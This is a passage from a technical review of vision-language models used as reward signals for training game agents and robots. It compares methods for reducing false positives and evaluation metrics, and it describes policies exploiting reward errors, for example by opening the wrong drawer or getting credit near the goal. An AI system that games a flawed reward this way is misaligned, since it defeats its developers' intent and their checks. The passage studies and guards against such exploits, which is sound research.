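Agents trained with either VLM reward did worse than agents given no added reward in all three games, although the difference in Montezuma's Revenge was small. Adding the VLM rewards to DEIR also removed much of DEIR's benefit in MiniGrid and Crafter. Yet the Pixl2R model had looked very accurate on Crafter's ordinary test pairs. Maps from Montezuma's Revenge show that agents received rewards across large parts of the rooms, including for falling off cliffs.

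False positives may not explain the whole loss. In Crafter, the fixed instructions directed agents towards mining a diamond and didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacked. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this hindered the agents. In MiniGrid, the models also missed many real successes.

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues isolated the errors better by replacing the VLM with a program that read the agent's exact position in Montezuma's Revenge, then introducing errors deliberately. The agents had to leave through a particular door, and every agent in the table also received an exploration bonus called RND. Learning speed is the area under the learning curve.

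| Instruction reward added to RND | Agents reaching the goal | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct rewards | 100% | 0.608 |
| Small rewards for coming near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Rewards for steps in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

When instructions could be rewarded in any order, agents got stuck on the last one, walking left to the door without first getting the key. Huang and colleagues treat the agents with no instruction reward as the case where every reward is a false negative, and conclude that false positives are worse. But this conclusion depends on RND, which gave the agents another signal to learn from when instruction rewards were missing. Without RND, agents with no instruction reward never reached the goal, while agents with correct instruction rewards always did.

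The RND agents also found a shorter route than the one in the instructions, jumping straight to a rope and skipping a ladder and a conveyor belt. This violates the theorem's assumption that every successful route includes the listed steps, so even a reward that follows the instructions correctly can hold an agent back.

In a further test, the researchers either removed a percentage of the correct rewards or added one-off rewards of 0.1 to the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false rewards did more damage, but equal percentages don't mean equal amounts of error. If a game has 97 rewarded steps and 10,000 irrelevant states, a rate of 10 per cent removes about 10 correct rewards but adds 1,000 false ones. Even if each false reward is a tenth the size of a correct one, the false rewards add up to about ten times as much as the rewards removed.

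### Paying once, and only above a threshold

Huang and colleagues' remedy is BiMI, short for Binary Mutual Information. Its reward for instruction l is

r = max(1[p ≥ q] − f(l), 0)

where p is the similarity between the agent's recent behaviour and the instruction, and the bracket equals 1 if p reaches the threshold q and 0 otherwise. After one payment, the agent moves on to the next instruction, so it can't accumulate partial matches. The term f(l) is the instruction's share of all detections under the previous version of the policy. If "climb the ladder" accounted for 60 per cent of detections, its reward falls to 0.4, because such frequent detections are suspicious.

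The threshold comes from a set of correct pairs of behaviour and instruction, and accepts about 90 per cent of them. It doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate, because the set contains no failures.

| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R, threshold only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Pixl2R, full BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
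| ELLM−, threshold only | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM−, full BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.42 |
| ELLM−, full BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

The threshold alone more than doubled Pixl2R's score in MiniGrid but made little difference in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are already scarce. In Crafter, the full method lowered Pixl2R's original score by 15 per cent and ELLM−'s by 12 per cent. Agents in Crafter have to eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and the frequency term penalises the instructions to do so.

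BiMI worked best when combined with the exploration bonus, DEIR. In Montezuma's Revenge, the combination scored 53 to 60 per cent higher than DEIR alone, and in MiniGrid the two were about equal. In Crafter, the combination scored well below DEIR's 19.7, and below the 16.8 that agents scored with no added reward. Reducing false positives made these rewards less harmful, but adding them to DEIR gave a clear advantage only in Montezuma's Revenge.

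### Tuning the prompt on a few demonstrations

Gumbsch and colleagues reduce false positives by rewriting the question. Their method, Demo2Reward, needs three to ten demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. It cuts each demonstration off after every step, so a recording of 100 steps yields 100 clips, most of them unfinished. The search then works as follows:

1. A VLM called the critic judges every clip using the current instruction.
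2. A second VLM, the meta-critic, receives a labelled demonstration, the critic's error rates and five clips that it misjudged. It writes a new instruction.
3. The critic judges the clips again. The new instruction replaces the old one only if its score is higher.
4. After 100 rounds, the search stops. Ten separate searches run for each task, and the best instruction becomes the fixed prompt for training.

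The score for an instruction p is

O(p) = TNR(p) + 0.01 × TPR(p)

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the critic rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. Lowering the false positive rate by one percentage point adds as much to the score as accepting every finished clip. A prompt that makes the critic reject everything therefore scores 1, close to the maximum of 1.01. A search that reaches such a prompt rarely finds a better one, so the method runs ten searches.

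On PickPlace-Can, where a robot puts a can into the right container, the original instruction scored 0.749 and the best new one 1.007. The new prompt requires the can to be stable and the gripper to have let go. Results for four simulated tasks show how the error rates changed:

| Task | False positives: before | False positives: after | Successes detected: before | Successes detected: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
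| PickPlace-Can | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Stick-Pull | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

On PickPlace-Can, the new prompt can be the better choice even though it misses almost a third of the successes the original detects. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts, 5 per cent succeed, and the rates in the table apply. The original prompt rewards all 50 successes and about 248 of the 950 failures, so only about 17 per cent of the rewarded attempts are real successes. The new prompt rewards about 34 attempts, all real successes. Once half the attempts succeed, 79 per cent of the original prompt's rewards would be correct, so its false positives do most harm early in training.

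The rates may not generalize, because they come from the same three demonstrations that the search used to choose the prompt. The unfinished clips also show a competent robot partway through the task, not the fumbles of an untrained policy or the poses a policy might find by exploiting the reward.

Some of the prompts seem closely fitted to the recordings. The main prompt for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot to be visible near the spout, a cue that a real kitchen wouldn't have. In an alternative prompt for closing a box, the questions are whether the robot has lifted the box and whether a green dot is visible on top, with no mention of the cover. Policies trained with this prompt still did about as well as those trained with the other prompts, presumably because these cues coincided with success in the simulator.

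Policy training is therefore a better test than the clips. The VLM judged each attempt once, at the end, and the learning algorithms also used the demonstrations. On four Meta-World tasks, the tuned prompts raised success rates by up to 40 percentage points. On the mug task, the results were close to those with the true reward. Policies also improved on NutAssembly-Square, even though the tuned prompt detected far fewer successes in the clips. This is consistent with false positives doing more harm than missed successes, but the VLM may also recognise a finished task more easily at the end of an attempt, after the gripper has moved away.

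On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the tuned prompt matched a handwritten reward and beat the original prompt by about 20 percentage points after 100 attempts. The handwritten reward was also a proxy, since it checked only whether the gripper had reached a target position, not whether the lid was on the pot.

### A video model as the only reward

Demonstrations gave those policies a head start. The robots in *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) began with random actions and received no demonstrations, true rewards or success labels. Their only reward came from the SOLE-R1 model, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to follow a task through video.

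At each step, the model receives the goal, the first frame, some recent frames and its previous estimate. It describes what has changed and whether the change helps, then gives a progress score between −100 and 100. The reward is this score after clipping and rescaling.

The model's training data include 1.2 million written explanations from about 41,000 videos, along with general exercises in spatial and temporal reasoning. In simulation, Schroeder and colleagues inserted random actions into expert demonstrations. A robot might, for example, drop an object after grasping it, then either recover or fail. They also reversed short sections of real videos. The model first learned to imitate the explanations and scores, and was then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores.

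SOLE-R1 was tested on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot. With SOLE-R1, policies reached at least 50 per cent success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. RoboReward and Robometer had almost no success outside Meta-World.

The success measure is lenient because an attempt counts as a success if the condition holds at any moment, even if the robot then drops the object. But the same measure applies to every reward model, so it doesn't explain SOLE-R1's lead. The real-robot results come from one training run per task.

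To look for reward hacking, Schroeder and colleagues plotted each model's estimate of progress against the policy's actual success. Estimated progress was high in most failures with GPT-5 and Gemini but low in most failures with SOLE-R1. In the SOLE-R1 failures, the reward was often too flat or noisy to learn from, and the robot hovered near an object or kept tapping a handle.

They also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause:

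| Main cause | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a success that didn't happen | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Couldn't tell the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

These are shares of each model's failures, so they don't show how often each error occurred overall. But they suggest that with SOLE-R1, false negatives replaced many of the false positives. Unlike Huang and colleagues' agents, these robots had no exploration bonus, and 16 tasks stayed below 50 per cent.

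Retraining SOLE-R1 without parts of its data affected the two kinds of failure differently. Removing the written reasoning made the rewards flatter and slower to respond to small but important changes, such as fingers closing on an object. Removing the failed attempts produced by random actions substantially increased reward hacking, even though the reversed videos remained in the data. This supports Tian and colleagues' argument that rewound videos can't replace real failures. Removing the general spatial and temporal exercises lowered overall success and increased hacking.

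### Choosing and combining remedies

Written reasoning doesn't always help. When Gumbsch and colleagues asked an ordinary Qwen model to explain its judgments, the resulting policies did worse on both tasks tested. Using the full video or adding a demonstration to the prompt also made the policies worse, and a larger model didn't help. SOLE-R1 was trained on explanations tied to known progress, which may account for the difference.

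Adding cameras can remove a different source of error. From one fixed viewpoint, a gripper in front of a mug can look the same as a gripper touching it, so a policy can earn false rewards anywhere along the camera's line of sight to the mug. A second camera at an angle would show the gap, but the model must be able to combine the views. SOLE-R1 used an external camera and one on the robot's wrist, while GPT-5 and Gemini did better with the external camera alone and sometimes described several robots when given a combined picture. If a model can't combine views, an engineer could switch cameras between attempts instead, so that a pose that looks right from only one side doesn't always earn a reward.

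If a program can reliably check success, the reward for success doesn't have to come from a VLM. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps a correct sparse reward and uses a VLM's preferences only for potential-based shaping, which doesn't change which policy is best. Shaping sped up learning on every task tested, though the improvement over the sparse reward was slight where the VLM's labels were poor. Adding RL-VLM-F's learned reward directly to the sparse reward helped with opening a window and a microwave, but interfered with learning to press a button, turn on a burner and flip a light switch.

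Another option is to update the reward model as the policy changes, as Koussios and colleagues do, so that it adapts to the states the policy now visits. But a symmetry rule like theirs can't correct a model that accepts both a failure and its mirror image.

None of these methods reveals whether the current policy has found a new error, so someone still needs to watch its behaviour. The most useful attempts to check are recent ones that earned high rewards. If 10 per cent of them are really failures, a random sample of 29 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 1 per cent are failures, the sample needs to be about 300 for the same chance. Each round of checking needs a fresh sample, because the policy may have changed since the last one. The checker should also watch some low-scoring attempts, since an attempt in which the robot briefly grasps the mug but gets no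 reward for it won't appear among the high scores.

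## Which measurements predict that a reward can be trusted

Training a policy on a real robot is slow and can damage equipment, so developers want to judge from recorded videos whether a reward model is good enough. The model's accuracy on videos is a useful guide when they resemble what the policy will do during training, but a much poorer one when training involves a new simulator, a different starting policy or an unusual kind of failure.

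### Accuracy and training on the same tasks

Lee and colleagues tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy success on three tasks from Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They fine-tuned a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, to predict the simulator's own progress scores from video, saving copies at different stages. They measured the mean absolute error (MAE) of the original model and each copy on new attempts, then trained policies with each as the reward. The correlation between accuracy and the policies' success was 0.83.

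The correlation is strong, but the copies were all versions of one model, and the test videos came from the tasks that the policies then practised. A half-trained copy probably makes more errors of every kind, so almost any measure of accuracy would have correlated too. The result doesn't show that comparing MAE would identify the better of two unrelated reward models.

The type of score also mattered. Policies trained on learned progress scores improved nearly as fast as those trained on the simulator's true yes-or-no reward, but policies trained on a learned yes-or-no reward improved much more slowly. A likely explanation is that a wrong yes or no is off by the whole range, while a wrong progress score is often off by one level. Sparsity can't explain the difference, because the true reward was just as sparse as the learned yes-or-no reward.

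Two other studies used LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. In one, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained policies from scratch on two tasks with different versions of Robometer. Policies learned fastest with the version trained on both preferences and failed attempts. That version also ranked attempts best, with a Kendall's tau of 0.92, compared with 0.74 for the version trained without failed attempts and 0.63 for the version trained without either.

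*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) measured the precision and recall of reward models on about 10,000 attempts for each of four groups of LIBERO tasks. Two reward models, one of them Robometer, did poorly on the same group, and policies improved least on that group. These measurements can help engineers predict which tasks policies will fail to learn with a given reward model.

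### Results on real robots

The table shows success rates on four real tasks before and after training, with 20 trials for each rate. Lee and colleagues ran the first two tasks with RoboReward 8B, and Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues ran the other two with RoboReward 4B.

| Task | Before | Human reward | Robometer | RoboReward | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | 75% | – | 50% | 10% |
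| Open a drawer | 10% | 90% | – | 80% | 45% |
| Put a bowl on the table | 20% | – | 85% | 55% | – |
| Put corn in a pot, then put the lid on | 20% | – | 70% | 20% | – |

All four experiments started from a policy trained on many robot demonstrations. The learning method, DSRL, left that policy unchanged and learned which random inputs to feed it, so the robot mostly chose among movements it could already make. The bowl task took about 40 minutes of robot time.

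With twenty trials, a measured rate of 50 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 30 to 70 per cent, so RoboReward's shortfall against the human reward on the monkey task could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for its lead over Gemini, 10 successes to 2. However, Gumbsch and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues' study as an example of real-robot work that relies on single training runs, and another run might have produced a different result. The two models also rank in the same order on RoboRewardBench, but with only two models the rankings would match by chance half the time.

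On the bowl task, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also counted how often each reward model's success detections were correct. Robometer made 18 correct detections and no false ones. RoboReward made 6 correct detections and 45 false ones, often because the robot had moved a different object. On the corn task, RoboReward frequently detected a success when the corn had landed near the pot, and the robot then moved on to the lid.

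RoboReward raised success on the bowl task from 20 to 55 per cent, although 88 per cent of its detections were false. A policy's improvement therefore doesn't prove that its reward is accurate. The comparison also put RoboReward at a disadvantage, because it was trained to score complete attempts but was used here to determine when to stop unfinished ones.

### Why TOPReward's results differ between papers

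TOPReward did very well in its own paper and poorly in Robometer's. Both papers measured value-order correlation (VOC), which checks whether scores rise over the course of a successful video, and both ran TOPReward on Qwen3-VL-8B.

| | TOPReward's paper | Robometer's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 33 Open X-Embodiment datasets; ManiRewardBench | Datasets related to Robometer's training data; unseen scenes |
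| Type of correlation | Spearman | Pearson |
| TOPReward | 0.87; 0.94 | 0.42; 0.40 |
| Robometer | 0.84; 0.86 | 0.92; 0.94 |

The choice between Spearman and Pearson correlation doesn't explain the difference, because Chen, Harrison and colleagues also report Pearson correlations, which are 0.86 and 0.92 for TOPReward. Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the scores, while a high Pearson correlation also requires them to rise in a fairly straight line.

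The choice of videos doesn't explain the difference either. Both papers test on Jaco Play, a dataset recorded with one type of robot arm. TOPReward scored 0.91 on it in its own paper and 0.50 in Robometer's, although the two tests may have used different episodes.

The prompt is a more likely cause. TOPReward reports that adding a chat format nearly halved its VOC with Qwen. People usually use a chat format with Qwen, and if the Robometer comparison did so too, that alone could account for most of the gap. Anyone who adopts TOPReward should therefore repeat the test with their own prompt and software.

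The papers also seem to disagree about how well TOPReward handles failures, but they tested different outputs. Robometer's paper used the plain probability of "True", and TOPReward ranked attempts of different quality only slightly better than chance. TOPReward's paper used its two-prompt success score, rescaled across all the test videos, and it separated successes from failures about as well as Robometer did. An engineer therefore needs to check the particular output that will serve as the reward.

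### Why RoboReward worked on a real arm but not in Meta-World

Gumbsch and colleagues trained policies on four simulated Meta-World tasks, with ten runs per task. Policies trained with rewards from RoboReward 8B learned almost nothing on any of the tasks, while those trained on the true reward peaked at 60 to 80 per cent success. As in Lee and colleagues' experiments, RoboReward gave one score at the end of each attempt.

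One explanation is that RoboReward was trained only on videos of real robots. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) tested it on attempts from RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. Given one successful and one failed attempt, RoboReward 8B scored the successful one higher 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Its first place on RoboRewardBench, which contains only real videos, did not predict this result.

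The starting policy may also matter. Lee and colleagues' robot began with a policy pretrained on a large dataset, while Gumbsch and colleagues used three demonstrations per task. The robots in Schroeder and colleagues' experiments began with random movements, and training with RoboReward and Robometer had almost no success outside Meta-World. A random policy produces clumsy behaviour that is rare in robot datasets, so a reward model may misjudge much of it. No study has yet changed only the images or only the starting policy, so it isn't clear which matters more.

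### What each measure misses

Every common measure reduces many judgements to one number and can hide an error that a policy will exploit.

| Measure | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| VOC on successful videos | Whether scores rise over time | High scores for failed attempts |
| MAE | Average distance from the correct score | Whether the errors are false positives |
| Kendall's tau | Whether better attempts get higher scores | Scores that are all too high, so that failures pass the threshold |
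| AUC | How often a success outscores a failure | A rare kind of failure that looks like success |
| EPIC distance | Correlation with the true reward, ignoring shaping | States missing from the sample |

A model with a lower mean absolute error (MAE) can still give more false rewards. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts succeed and should score 5, while the other 90 fail and should score 1. Model A gives every success a 5 and every failure a 2, so its MAE is 0.9. Model B scores everything correctly except for ten failures, which it gives a 5, so its MAE is 0.4. If only a 5 earns a reward, all of A's rewards are correct, but half of B's go to failures.

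Something similar happened with GPT-5 mini, which came second on RoboRewardBench. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used its progress scores to detect failures in 100 real attempts, it caught only 20 per cent of them. RoboReward 4B, which ranked two places lower, caught 69 per cent. RoboRewardBench uses a final score, whereas the failure test used a score for each frame. Even so, a developer who chose between the two models by rank would have picked the one that missed more failures.

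AUC doesn't measure how far apart the scores of successes and failures are. On 400 real attempts, *Dream2Reward* reports an AUC of 0.95 for its own model, with an average gap of 0.38 between successes and failures, and an AUC of 0.93 for Robometer, with an average gap of 0.25. The gaps are only roughly comparable because the paper rescaled each model's scores separately.

### A policy that improved and also learned the wrong task

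AUC can also hide a whole category of failure. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and used the simulator's records to sort its attempts into successes, failures that opened the upper drawer, and other failures. Before training, 17.2 per cent of attempts succeeded and 14.1 per cent opened the upper drawer. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

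| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A developer who checked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. The problem also appeared when Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials per condition. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials before training, 24.2 per cent after training with Robometer and 10.0 per cent after training on the completion measure.

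Robometer had looked accurate beforehand, with an AUC of 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts. But between successes and wrong-drawer failures alone, its AUC was 0.539, close to guessing. The overall figure is a weighted average:

AUC = λ × AUC(wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) × AUC(other failures)

where λ is the share of failures that opened the wrong drawer, here about 0.17. The second AUC must therefore be about 0.91, and it dominates the result because most failures made little progress and were easy to reject.

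This seems to conflict with the result on the bowl task, where Robometer made no false detections. The results probably differ because a bowl looks unlike the other objects on a table, while two drawers in the same cabinet differ mainly in position.

### Newer models in late 2026

General models have improved since RoboReward's developers published their ranking. *FLORA* (2026), which introduces a set of open models for robot data, reports an MAE of 0.400 for its own reward model, 0.554 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.665 for RoboReward. It also tested whether models could find the steps at which a robot fails. FLORA's model had the lowest MAE of the three but found only 53.3 per cent of these steps, and no other model found more than 11.7 per cent.

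A better prompt can make a large difference to a general model. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, asked GPT-5.3 to reward a robot for unfolding a shirt, but gave it a video of a robot folding one. The model wrote code that rewarded any change in the image from one frame to the next. Their remedy separates describing from judging:

1. The VLM lists the objects in the scene, including ones that don't matter for the task.
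2. With that list but without the instruction, it describes what the robot does.
3. In a separate query, the model receives the description and the instruction. It writes down what success would look like and scores each moment against that.

With this method, GPT-6 Astra came first on three benchmarks, including RoboRewardBench and Robometer's unseen scenes. The older Gemini 3 Flash roughly matched Robometer and RoboReward without any robot training. The comparison did not include FLORA's model.

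Memmel and colleagues also used the scores to train real robots. When the task was to pick up one particular object, TOPReward gave high rewards for both an ice cream cone and a banana, and the policy learned little from it. Their own method worked much better. They also report improvements on two tasks with a two-armed robot, but those policies learned from recorded attempts and so could not search for errors in the reward. Their method also needs the whole video, so it can score an attempt only after the attempt ends.

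### What a sound test contains

A test set needs real failures, sorted by type. For each type, the developer should report how many failures would earn a reward at the threshold planned for training. One overall figure isn't enough, as the drawer experiment shows.

A test of a reward model also needs wrong instructions that are close to the right one. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues showed Robometer videos of two different tasks, it picked the one that matched the instruction 97.6 per cent of the time. That result did not predict the trouble with drawers. A harder test would keep the video of the middle drawer opening and change the instruction to "open the upper drawer".

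Jeung and colleagues found that rewording an instruction can turn a failure into a success in many VLMs, so the test should include paraphrases. The developer should score videos of both successes and failures, using several wordings for each video, and look at the spread of the scores, which an average would hide.

The most useful videos for testing a reward show the policy's own attempts. Before training, a developer can run the starting policy, sort its attempts by outcome and compare the average reward for each outcome. Luo and colleagues argue that an outcome will become more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it could replace, even if success scores higher still.

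Suppose a robot that should move the red mug produces these results:

| Outcome | Average reward | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the red mug | 0.80 | 20% | 40% |
| Moves the blue mug | 0.75 | 15% | 27% |
| Moves neither | 0.10 | 65% | 32% |

The last column applies the formula for the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, with β = 0.5 and each attempt given the average reward for its outcome. Attempts that move the red mug and attempts that move the other mug both become more common, at the expense of attempts that move neither. With a much weaker penalty, attempts that move the red mug would eventually dominate because their average reward is slightly higher, but training often stops long before that.

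Luo and colleagues' check predicted correctly in all nine studies where they used it. In one, a robot had to stack a red cube with a decoy nearby, and they predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Training with Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and caused no such rise in the other two.

The check can also show what to fix. In the drawer task, the false reward came from moving an object the instruction didn't mention. Luo and colleagues redrew each video with such objects back in their starting positions and had Robometer score the new version. Wrong-drawer failures then rose by only 1.9 points, while successes rose by 14.1. Redrawing the video is easy in a simulator but much harder with a real camera.

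Someone still has to sort the attempts, and the sample won't include failures that the starting policy never produces. Checks on recent attempts during training should therefore count each kind of failure as well as the successes. If a trusted reward exists for even one similar task, training a second policy on it gives a useful comparison. In the drawer experiment, that comparison showed that the reward model caused the wrong-drawer failures, not the task or the learning method.
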